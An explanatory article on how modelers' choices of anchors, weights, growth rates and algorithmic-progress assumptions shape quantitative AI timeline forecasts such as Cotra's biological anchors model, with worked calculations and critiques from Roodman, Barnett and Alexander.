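# Modeler degrees of freedom in quantitative AI timeline models

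## How a compute-based model turns inputs into a date

A quantitative AI timeline model estimates when very capable AI will arrive, usually as a range of dates with a probability for each. Its builder enters estimates of the resources needed to build such a system and of how fast the supply of those resources is growing. The best-known models measure both in computing power. Many of their inputs cannot yet be measured. The modeler's degrees of freedom are the choices of structure, inputs and adjustments that the builder has to make but the evidence doesn't settle. Critics charge that there are enough of these choices for a builder to get whatever date they already found plausible.

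Most compute-based models forecast when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. TAI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Later models borrow most from the one Ajeya Cotra built in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra quantified the definition: TAI makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five.

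The approach predates Cotra's report. In the 1990s, as she told Filan, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated how powerful a computer the human brain is, followed the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI roughly when a machine that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early, because even with a computer that could run a brain, someone still has to find the program, and that search also takes computation. Her model therefore counts the computation needed to train an AI system as well as to run one. Forecasts still use much the same inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the long, fairly smooth fall in the price of computation and rough bounds on the brain's computation as the two facts behind many of them.

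### The crossing point

Training computation is the total arithmetic a computer does while fitting an AI model to its data. Modelers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each in effect a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Cotra estimates that the largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 10³⁵ FLOP would be twelve orders of magnitude larger.

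In its 2022 guide to Cotra's model, the research institute Epoch AI splits the forecast into two questions: how much training computation TAI would need, given the algorithms of a fixed year, and when a developer could afford that much. Modelers can't measure the first because nobody has built TAI, so they guess at it from an anchor, a known quantity such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. For the second, they can extrapolate from records of developers' spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms.

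Better algorithms do the same job with less computation. Modelers account for this with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms since the base year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the base year counts as 10²⁶. Modelers can instead leave the supply of compute unadjusted and lower the requirement each year, which gives the same date. Using a single multiplier is a simplification. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects that uses effective compute, acknowledges that this treats algorithmic progress as one-dimensional and misses improvements that help more at one scale than at another. It also leaves out the supply and quality of data.

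Now suppose that effective compute grows by the same factor g every year, and that the requirement lies N orders of magnitude above the largest run so far. After t years effective compute has grown by a factor of gᵗ. It meets the requirement when gᵗ = 10ᴺ, and taking logarithms gives the simplest compute-based model there is:

years to wait = N / log₁₀(g)

The denominator is the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year, about 0.40 if it grows 2.5x a year and 0.56 if it grows 3.6x.

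Two modelers who both count from 2020 can reach the same date from very different inputs. One estimates that computation must grow by 12 orders of magnitude to reach TAI. At 2.5x a year, that takes 30.2 years, which gives 2050. The other estimates 16.7 orders of magnitude but assumes growth of 3.6x a year, which takes 30.0 years and also gives 2050, even though this modeler thinks TAI needs about fifty thousand times as much computation as the first one does.

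Neither pair of numbers is outlandish. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the gap at twelve orders of magnitude and Cotra's assumed yearly growth at 3.6x. A gap of 16.7 orders of magnitude is still smaller than the roughly 18 that her highest anchor implies. The table applies the formula to three gaps and three growth rates. The last column uses 10.7x, which the retrospective takes from Epoch AI's more recent data.

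| Gap in 2020 | 2.5x a year | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 orders of magnitude | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 16.7 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 | 2036 |

In the middle row, raising the growth rate from 3.6x to 10.7x a year brings the date forward by ten years. At 3.6x a year, lowering the compute requirement by one order of magnitude brings the date forward by only 1.8 years, so a modeler would have to lower it by about five and a half orders of magnitude to get the same shift.

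### Slowing growth and spread-out inputs

The formula is a simplification. Builders of actual models do not expect growth to stay constant for thirty years, if only because spending on training cannot outgrow the world economy forever. The interactive model that Epoch AI put online in 2023 shows the usual remedy in a compact form. For each year it multiplies three quantities: the money invested in the largest training run, the FLOP a dollar buys, and the gain from better algorithms. TAI counts as achievable in the first year in which the product exceeds the requirement. Investment has a ceiling, a set share of gross world product, and so do the gains from algorithms. If v is the value the trend alone would give and l is the ceiling, the model uses

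l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

When the trend value v is much smaller than the ceiling l, the result is almost exactly v. When v reaches l, the result is only 63% of v, and it approaches l as v grows further. The modeler chooses both the height of the ceiling and how early the curve starts to bend.

If growth is uneven, the forecast date is the year when the yearly gains in orders of magnitude add up to N. A slowdown in growth is therefore another way to get a mid-century date. If the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and effective compute grows 3.6x a year for ten years and 2x a year after that, it reaches the requirement in about 2051, compared with 2042 if growth stays at 3.6x. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found a delay of similar size for a different milestone, AI that can complete tasks that take a skilled human a month, with 80% reliability.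 The milestone came seven years later when they replaced the simple trend with one tied to OpenAI's own projection of its computing power. Their result depends on a theory that task length grows in proportion to compute, and they describe their experimental support for it as limited.

Builders also replace single numbers with probability distributions. Epoch AI's program draws a value for each uncertain input, simulates the coming years, records when the lines cross, and repeats this many times. The share of runs in which the lines have crossed by a given year is the model's probability of TAI by that year, and the median date is the year when that share reaches 50%. With the default inputs, the median is 2029, and the probability reaches 10% by 2025 and 90% by 2084. The long tail presumably comes from runs in which the lines don't cross before the ceilings take effect and then take decades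 to do so.

Even the median depends on whether the modeler assumes that TAI arrives by a certain date. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled its distribution so that every arrival fell within this century, which made its published dates conditional on TAI arriving by 2100. Epoch AI reports that in Cotra's model, the probability of TAI is about 47% before 2050, reaches 50% in 2052, and is about 78% before 2100. Rescaling that distribution to this century would move the median to the year when the original probability reaches 39%, some years before 2050, without changing any input.

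### Where the modeler has to choose

Between the first guess about the requirement and the published date, a modeler has to settle at least these things:

- Which anchors to use, and what weight (probability) to give each. The requirement that came out of Cotra's model, she told Filan, spans about 22 orders of magnitude.
- How fast spending, hardware and algorithms improve. Epoch AI took its rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision, then multiplied it by a factor for other kinds of AI that came from an internal poll.
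- What prior to start from, and how strongly past failures count against low requirements. Epoch AI made an adjustment of this kind because training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced TAI.
- What shape of curve to extend into the future: a constant exponential, one that flattens toward a ceiling, or one that steepens as AI starts to help with AI research.
- What threshold counts as arrival. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047. For the full automation of labor it is 2116.
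- How far to move from the model's output to the date one actually believes. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its output as the authors' all-things-considered view.

Epoch AI's method gives an upper bound on the compute requirement, which is a good reason to shift probability toward lower values. The model's builders did this by scaling the distribution by 5/7 around 10²⁵ FLOP, but the page gives no reason for choosing 5/7. If the scaling applies to the exponents, as seems to be the intention, a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. At growth of 3.6x a year, covering those two orders of magnitude takes more than three years.

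### A weak charge and a strong one

Some critics say only that the modeler's open choices are wide enough to permit many different dates. Others make the stronger claim that the modeler tuned the model, setting those choices so that the output would match a date already thought plausible. A modeler can do this without noticing. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021) made a version of this charge against compute-based forecasts.

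There is considerable evidence for the weak charge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a median of 2052 for Cotra's model and 2043 for one that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson kept Cotra's training requirements but changed how spending on research responds over time. Epoch AI's interactive model has the same basic structure but estimates the training requirement differently, and its median is 2029. In a review for the research organization RAND that also covers surveys and prediction markets, Sarma and colleagues conclude that precise dates remain highly sensitive to definitions and methods. They want outsiders to run sensitivity analyses, which vary a model's inputs to see how far the output moves. The review's preface discloses that language models drafted most of it, with people directing and checking the text.

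Some of the 23-year gap between those medians, however, comes from the later builders' newer data rather than from modeler freedom. When a measurement requires a change in the growth rate, the modeler has one less choice to make, and the older date was based on a less accurate number. The weak charge applies only to the range of inputs that the evidence allowed at the time.

However wide that range is, it cannot establish the strong charge, because nothing in the finished arithmetic distinguishes an honest model from a tuned one. In the two routes to 2050, one modeler might have settled on 12 orders and 2.5x a year for reasons she would have given without knowing the resulting date. The other might have wanted 2050 from the start, taken a gap of 16.7 orders, and tried growth rates until one produced that date. A sensitivity analysis would show only that either of them could have published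 2034 or 2062.

A match between the output and the modeler's expectation doesn't prove tuning either. A tuned model will match, but an untuned one may match too, because the expectation rested on the same facts about chips and brains that went into the model. The match is still some evidence of tuning, and it is stronger evidence when the permitted range is wide and the expectation was narrow, since an honest calculation could then easily have missed. The weak charge therefore makes the strong one more credible. It is also necessary for the strong one, because a modeler with no open choices has nothing to tune. To establish the strong charge, a critic also needs evidence about how the modeler worked: which values she tried and dropped, whether she had seen the resulting date when she dropped them, and whether her judgment calls all lean the same way.

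A modeler who chose 12 orders of magnitude and 2.5x annual growth in good faith, without tuning them to reach a particular date, is still open to the weaker criticism that the date depends on her judgment. Her model would have returned 2042 if she had judged growth to be 3.6x.

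## Choosing the biological anchors and their weights

In her 2020 report, Cotra makes six guesses, each based on a comparison with biology, about the size of the smallest training run that would produce TAI with the algorithms of 2020. She treats each guess as a hypothesis, draws a probability distribution around it, and gives it a weight. Her estimate of the compute requirement is the weighted sum of these distributions.

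### Six guesses at one number

Three of the hypotheses start from the speed of the brain. Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumes that a transformative system would need about ten times that to run. From the ratio of computation to size in existing neural networks, she infers that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The computation needed to train it is

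training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the system does per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it needs to learn from, with K and α estimated from how existing models behave as they grow. Cotra puts α at about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience that goes into one useful data point. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a research project might not get any for months.

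The effective horizon length, H, is the input Cotra is least sure of. She finds everything from one second to several years plausible, and she divides that range, "somewhat arbitrarily" by her own account, into short, medium and long horizon hypotheses, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

Her case for a long horizon is that people learn far more efficiently than neural networks. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a professional player trains for a few years. She expects that a transformative system would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person, and that developers would have to train for that ability, because no hand-written learning algorithm comes close. In evolution, each test of whether one brain learned better than another took about a generation, so each data point in a similar search might take months or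 years. She also lists reasons a shorter horizon might be enough. Human supervisors can reward a good step without waiting for the final outcome, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones.

The other three hypotheses use different anchors. The lifetime hypothesis multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, about 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP before adjustments. The genome hypothesis keeps the brain-like speed and the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The evolution hypothesis adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumes an average population of 10²¹ creatures with nervous systems like those of nematodes (tiny worms). Together they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

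The table gives her median and weight for each hypothesis, and the year in which effective compute would reach the median if it started at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grew 3.6x a year. The years are only for comparing the hypotheses, because growth slows in her actual model, so the dates are later.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Year reached at 3.6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 |
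| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2034 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2039 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2047 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 |
| None of these | higher still | 10% | assumed not this century |

The modeler also chooses where to place each hypothesis. Cotra placed the lifetime hypothesis about three orders of magnitude above its anchor but left the evolution hypothesis at its anchor, although she thought developers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness. She called leaving it there "an easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed. She was also reluctant to lower it because it would have fallen below the long-horizon hypothesis, which seemed strange to her. Both decisions raise the compute requirement but hardly affect the median of the mixture. The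 evolution hypothesis would have stayed above the median even if she had lowered it by five orders of magnitude.

She then set the probability of requirements below 10²³ FLOP to zero in every distribution and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. She reasoned that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's were enough, some company would probably have built TAI already. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and moved the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

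### The reasons behind the weights

Cotra set the weights partly from the top down. She put the chance that evolution's computation or less would be enough at 90%, because AI systems had already learned tasks such as object recognition with vastly less computation than evolution used. She estimated that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution. She could accept 75% but didn't see how anyone would defend 50%. She put the chance that the long-horizon requirement or less would be enough at 80%, but could see someone else choosing a one-in-three chance.

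Among the hypotheses under which training would cost less, she gave the lifetime hypothesis 5%, because training a model takes many more examples than teaching a person. She gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training. She gave the genome hypothesis 10%. She calculated that, if it were right, developers could have trained a system that learns new video games as quickly as a person for a little over $2 million, but nobody had managed this despite various attempts.

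She gave the medium horizon the largest weight, 30%. She reasoned that tasks lasting hours or days seem to have much more economic impact than tasks lasting seconds, and that shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude but less plausibly by five or six. The long-horizon hypothesis got 15%, the remainder under the 80% total, and the evolution hypothesis got 10%, the remainder under the 90% total.

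These reasons don't determine the exact weights, such as whether the short horizon should get 20% or 30%. Cotra wrote that this step is "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the report, she warned that she had mostly worked on the structure and that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

### What moving the weights does

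To see how much the weights matter, suppose that each hypothesis puts all its probability on its median. The three hypotheses with the lowest medians have a combined weight of 35%. Adding the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65%, so the mixture's median is the medium-horizon value, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The next table shows the results of shifting some of the weight, with the same growth of 3.6x a year.

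| Change to Cotra's weights | Median requirement (FLOP) | Median year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 25% |
| 10 points from short to medium | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 15% |
| 10 points from medium to short | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 35% |
| 20 points from medium to genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 25% |
| 20 points from short to long | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 5% |
| 30 points from medium to short | 10³¹ | 2034 | 55% |

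Moving ten percentage points of weight between the short and medium horizons can change the chance of TAI by 2036 to as little as 15% or as much as 35%, but the median year stays at 2041. The median moves only when more than 15 points shift from one side of it to the other. It then moves further up than down, because the genome hypothesis is one order of magnitude below the medium horizon, while the next hypothesis above is 3.5 orders away. These weights therefore matter much more to someone planning for the next fifteen years than to someone who only wants the median.

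Treating the hypotheses as single values exaggerates this, since each one covers many orders of magnitude. Suppose each is instead a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude, a width chosen only for illustration. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the medium to the short horizon then raises the chance by 2036 from 25% to 30% and brings the median forward by about 0.9 years.

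The late end of the forecast depends on the weight for "none of these". Raising that weight from 10% to 25%, which Cotra considered defensible, and taking the 15 points from the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses would more than double the share of the forecast that rules out TAI this century. It would not change the median or the chance of TAI by 2036.

### The range Cotra published

Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version of the model. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, collects the figures. (Karnofsky was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra worked.)

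| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | about 2090 | about 2050 | about 2040 |

Some of this spread comes from assumptions other than the weights. The conservative version also assumes that the price of computation halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, and it sets a lower limit on how far hardware can improve. A commenter on the critique adds that the range is not a formal confidence interval, so the two outer versions are not necessarily equally far from the truth. Still, Cotra concedes the weak charge for early dates, writing that anything from 2% to 45% by 2036 "could potentially be defensible".

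A forecaster who has several versions available can also switch between them. The post *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives its author's results from rerunning Cotra's code with different inputs. In a later update, he wrote that his aggressive estimate now fitted his views best and that his median for artificial general intelligence was 2030 or earlier. He attributed the change to further conversations and thinking, so he chose the setting by judgment.

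Sources disagree slightly about the best-guess median. Cotra's official figure is 2050, which she rounded from the 2053 in her spreadsheet, according to the same commenter. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten also uses 2053, while his 2022 summary there, *Biological Anchors*, gives 2052, as does Epoch AI. These figures all fit one curve, which is at about 46% in 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and reaches 50% two or three years later.

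### Averaging rivals or combining measurements

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, objected to how it combines the hypotheses. Cotra averages their distributions, so the mixture gives some probability to every requirement that is likely under any of the hypotheses. Roodman argued that the hypotheses are all uncertain measurements of the same quantity, and that the Bayesian way to combine such measurements is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result.

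With only the short and long horizons, again as bell curves with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude, the equally weighted average has two humps, near 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. The product has a single, narrower hump between them, near 3 × 10³⁴, a range that is improbable under either hypothesis. Roodman acknowledged that this result is odd and explained that the product peaks at the estimate that is least unlikely given everything known.

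Multiplying the distributions for all six hypotheses, with equal widths, would make the median only about a year earlier than under Cotra's weighted average. But the chance of TAI by 2036 would fall from 25% to about 1%, because multiplication treats the six guesses as independent measurements, so each one narrows the combined distribution.

Other forum users replied that the hypotheses are mutually exclusive. If training needs only seconds of experience per data point, it does not need a year, so multiplying the two distributions makes no sense. Their argument about the mathematics is stronger, because Cotra defines each weight as the probability that the requirement follows that hypothesis's distribution, and averaging is correct for mutually exclusive possibilities.

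Roodman's more informal advice holds up better. He wanted modelers to ask how the frameworks could be reconciled, and he came to prefer a single framework with two levels, one for training a network and one for searching through possible designs, which corresponds to evolution. Cotra weights six hypotheses separately, but they overlap. The three horizon hypotheses, with 65% of the weight, cover different ranges of one continuous input, the horizon length H. She also gave the genome hypothesis some of its weight because it might indicate what share of the training data has to be long-horizon, which makes it partly a variant of the long-horizon hypothesis. By arguing directly about H, a modeler could replace several of these weights with one distribution, but would still have to choose its shape.

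### Many inputs, but only one of them uncertain

In 2022, the forecaster Matthew Barnett described Cotra's model as highly parameterized compared with simple alternatives such as Ray Kurzweil's graphs. Karnofsky found the model the most informative forecast available, but in his Cold Takes summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he counted its many assumptions as "a mark against the method's reliability".

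Barnett's main objection was that Cotra gives the compute requirement a very wide distribution but enters the growth of hardware, algorithms and spending as best guesses without any spread. The final range of dates therefore leaves out her considerable uncertainty about growth. With a compute gap of 12 orders of magnitude, raising growth from 2.5x to 10.7x a year brings the date forward by 18 years, not much less than the 23 years between the lifetime and evolution hypotheses at 3.6x.

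Barnett concluded that a more honest forecast would be wider, and also later because he thought hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra assumed. Before 2020 he had expected AI in very roughly 10 to 100 years, and the report did not change his mind. One commenter pointed out that extra uncertainty also makes early dates more likely, which should raise the probability of TAI by 2030. This is correct if the median stays the same. Barnett's case for later dates depends entirely on his claim about hardware.

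A reviewer commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines* defended the large number of inputs, arguing that the framework itself assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a high data requirement and a rate at which data collection improves, and still get a forecast. This flexibility is a good reason to use the framework to locate disagreements, but not to believe the 2050 forecast, because someone with different views would have gotten a different date from the same framework.

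Barnett praised the report's transparency, and his objection is not an accusation of tuning. Leaving out uncertainty about growth makes a forecast look too precise, but it doesn't push the forecast toward any particular year.

### Keeping only the middle anchor

The complaint about the number of these inputs would matter less if most of them made little difference. In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says this is true of the anchors. He says that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates.

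The arithmetic supports him on the median. With the same illustrative bell curves, the median is about 9 × 10³⁴ FLOP for the full mixture and 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium horizon alone, a difference of about 0.8 years at 3.6x a year. The other anchors mainly widen the forecast. Without them, the chance of TAI by 2036 falls from 25% to 15%, the date by which the chance reaches 10% is more than three years later, and the 10% assigned to "none of these" disappears.

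Alexander leaves open whether the result means that the model worked as intended or that Cotra was lucky. Her weights offer a simpler explanation. She put 35% of the weight below the medium horizon, 30% on it and 35% above, so the median has to fall close to the medium-horizon value, and removing the other anchors barely changes it. Keeping only the short horizon would have made the date about six years earlier than keeping only the medium horizon, and keeping only the long horizon would have made it about six years later.

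A better test of robustness is to vary the judgments that determine the median. Cotra could see someone giving only a one-third probability that the compute requirement is at or below the long-horizon hypothesis. If that person shared her 90% probability that it is at or below the evolution hypothesis, the median would move to the evolution hypothesis, 10⁴¹ FLOP. The date would then be about 12 years later at constant growth, and later still in a model where growth slows. Changing this one judgment within the range she considered reasonable moves the date far more than deleting five of her six hypotheses.

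None of this shows that she balanced the weights to get a date around 2050. Her stated reasons concern training methods, and the upper weights follow from totals she had set earlier. Someone who is unsure about a quantity and puts the most weight on the middle of its range will often end up with a balanced mixture, so the symmetry of the final numbers is weak evidence that she was aiming for a particular date.

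Alexander also argues that events have narrowed the choice of horizon. He cites METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, for the finding that these systems already do most tasks that take people seconds and are working through those that take hours. He concludes that this rules out the seconds anchor. But H in Cotra's formula is the length of experience behind one data point in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks the finished system performs. One of her arguments for a short horizon was that skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. If systems trained largely to predict the next word can complete tasks that take hours, that seems to favor the short horizon. No one has reached the amount of computation the short horizon calls for, either. Effective compute that starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows 10.7x a year reaches about 10²⁹ FLOP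 in 2026, which is two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median.

Deleting anchors also fails to test the inputs they share. The estimate of the brain's speed enters all three horizon hypotheses twice, because Cotra also derives the number of parameters from it, so their compute requirements rise with the 1.8th power of that estimate. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁵, the requirements for the short, medium and long horizons rise by 1.8 orders of magnitude, and those for the genome and lifetime hypotheses rise by one. At growth of 3.6x a year, this delays the medium horizon by more than three years, and the delay would be the same if Cotra had used that hypothesis alone.

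Alexander is right that the choice of horizon matters less when growth is fast. The seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons take 12.6 years to cover at 3.6x a year, but only 6.8 years at 10.7x.

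## Setting the rates of growth

Effective compute grows because developers spend more on training, a dollar buys more computation, training runs last longer, and algorithms improve. The yearly growth factor g is the product of these four gains, so in orders of magnitude they add up:

log₁₀(g) = log₁₀(s) + log₁₀(p) + log₁₀(d) + log₁₀(a)

Here the yearly growth factors are s for spending, p for FLOP per dollar, d for the duration of a run and a for algorithmic efficiency. Understating one of them by a given factor delays the projected date by the same amount, whichever one it is. A gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes ten years longer to close at 3.6x a year than at 10.7x.

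### Money, chips and time

Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years (1.41x a year) until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Tom Davidson, who extended her model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), split spending into three factors. World output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of chips used for training grows 55%, which together multiply spending by about 1.9 each year. Davidson capped the share of chips used for training at 10%. It reaches that cap around 2029, after which physical computation grows only about 25% a year.

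On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits both modelers with coming close on spending and the price of computation. The credit for spending is generous, given the newer Epoch AI data that John Crox used to re-run Davidson's model in 2025. In those data, spending on the largest training runs grows about 2.5x a year.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 1.32 times as much each year. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, expected slower progress and used 2.8 years. This was his only disagreement with Cotra that made the forecast date later, and he withdrew it in December 2023. He had measured chips by their speed on 32-bit numbers, but developers train AI with shorter number formats, on circuits built for those formats, and by that measure chips improve faster than he had assumed. The growth rates Crox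 used for computation per dollar range from 35% to 60% a year, depending partly on which years one compares. At 35%, the price halves every 2.3 years, close to Cotra's assumption.

Neither Cotra nor Davidson included the length of training runs. Whether that is an omission depends on how a modeler defines spending. If spending means the cost of renting chips for one run, a longer run costs more, and the modeler has already counted it. If it means the cost of buying the chips, a developer who keeps them running twice as long gets twice the computation for the same money, and the modeler has to add a separate term for duration. Lengthening runs can't add growth for long, because a three-month run made ten times longer would take two and a half years.

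Alexander uses the 3.6x figure for two different quantities. One is the yearly growth in physical computation in Epoch AI's data, which he multiplies by a 3.0x gain from algorithms to get 10.7x. The other is the total growth, including algorithms, that he attributes to Cotra and Davidson. Crox's figures for total growth are about 2.5x in Davidson's original model and about 12x in Epoch AI's data.

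Cotra's inputs also multiply to roughly 2.5x a year after 2025. Before then they imply much faster growth, since her $1 billion training run in 2025 buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 4,000 times as much as AlphaStar's run used. From 2020 to 2035, her inputs average between 3.3x and 3.7x a year, depending on which of her rates for algorithmic progress one uses. Alexander's 3.6x is therefore a fair average for the first fifteen years of her forecast but too high for the later ones, when each order of magnitude takes 2.5 years rather than the 1.8 that 3.6x implies.

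### Lengthening the sixteen months

Cotra and Davidson were further off on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Alexander says they assumed about 30% a year and that Epoch AI later estimated 200%.

Cotra's main evidence was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published in 2020. They trained six image-recognition models, released between 2012 and 2019, until each matched the 2012 performance of a network called AlexNet. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. On a curve fitted to the six results, the required computation halves every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. They also reported that the time commercial software took to solve a class of optimization problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months over 21 years.

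The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which mostly covers progress made before modern neural networks. Cotra didn't examine it closely and relied on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she gives these reasons:

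- Both results come from narrow problems with simple benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could optimize directly.
- Nobody has trained a transformative model, so researchers can't optimize the cost of training one. They can only improve proxies, such as image classifiers and language models, and hope that the gains carry over.
- A transformative model may need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, before its training cost halves.

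She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in whether and how far to adjust, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way. She also said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

There was a reasonable case for a shorter halving time. Hernandez and Brown held the goal fixed at what a network could do in 2012. Once researchers have found the easy savings on an old task, further gains may be smaller than on tasks that AI systems have only just begun to do. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Hobbhahn added that progress seemed faster on transformers, the networks behind language models, than on vision models. He also thought the estimate missed gains from using AI in the research itself and from software that helps chips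 run efficiently, such as compilers and programming libraries.

Cotra's judgment here could have moved the date by about eight years, even with the same study as evidence. A gain of 30 percent a year is a halving time of about 32 months, twice the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. Alexander's total of 3.6x a year then leaves 2.8x a year for everything else. With growth from everything else held fixed, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years to close at a halving time of 32 months and 18.0 years at 16 months. If Cotra had halved the 16 months instead of doubling it, the gain would have been 2.8x a year, nearly Epoch AI's later figure, and the gap would have closed in 13.4 years.

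### The ceiling that goes with the rate

Cotra set a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each of her six anchors, with faster progress for most of the anchors that require more compute. The training requirement halves every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, every 3 years for the short horizon and genome anchors, and every 2 years for the rest. She also capped the total fall in each requirement at two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium horizon, four for the long horizon, and five for evolution. The evidence for these twelve numbers is one study of image classifiers and a summary of an older study.

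Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is true only if the correction also removes the ceiling on total algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved 3x a year, developers would use up the three orders of magnitude allowed for the medium horizon in a little over six years, by 2026, and gain nothing after that.

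The table gives the year a developer could afford the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. It uses Cotra's $1 billion run in 2025 and her growth rates for spending and prices, and assumes algorithmic gains stop when they reach her ceiling. It leaves out her ceiling on spending, which would add less than a year.

| Fall in the training requirement | Ceiling kept | Ceiling removed |
|---|---|---|
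| Halves every two years | 2043 | 2042 |
| Falls 3x a year | 2043 | 2032 |

Changing either input alone moves the date by at most a year, but changing both moves it by eleven years. In a sensitivity analysis that varied one input at a time, algorithmic progress would have seemed hardly to matter.

### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Epoch AI still gives 3x a year as its headline figure, which its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes to new training techniques and better data. The estimate has known weaknesses because Epoch AI had few data points, combined results from different tests, and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. Crox used 1.5x in his conservative scenario to allow for critics who think Epoch AI's method overstates the gains.

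Others think 3x is too low. In an exchange on LessWrong, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and another participant agreed that the cost of matching what AI systems can already do ("catch-up" progress) falls by more than 3x a year. One of them suggested 10x to 32x (1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude). One reason was that the 3x figure leaves out gains from the stages of training that follow pre-training, the first and longest stage for a language model.

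The next table combines each estimate with Epoch AI's 3.6x growth in physical computation.

| Estimate | Gain a year | Halving time | Years to close 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, on average | 1.3x | 32 months | 17.9 |
| Crox, conservative scenario | 1.5x | 21 months | 16.4 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | 16 months | 15.3 |
| Epoch AI | 3x | 8 months | 11.6 |
| Exchange with Shah | 10x to 32x | 4 to 2 months | 7.7 to 5.8 |

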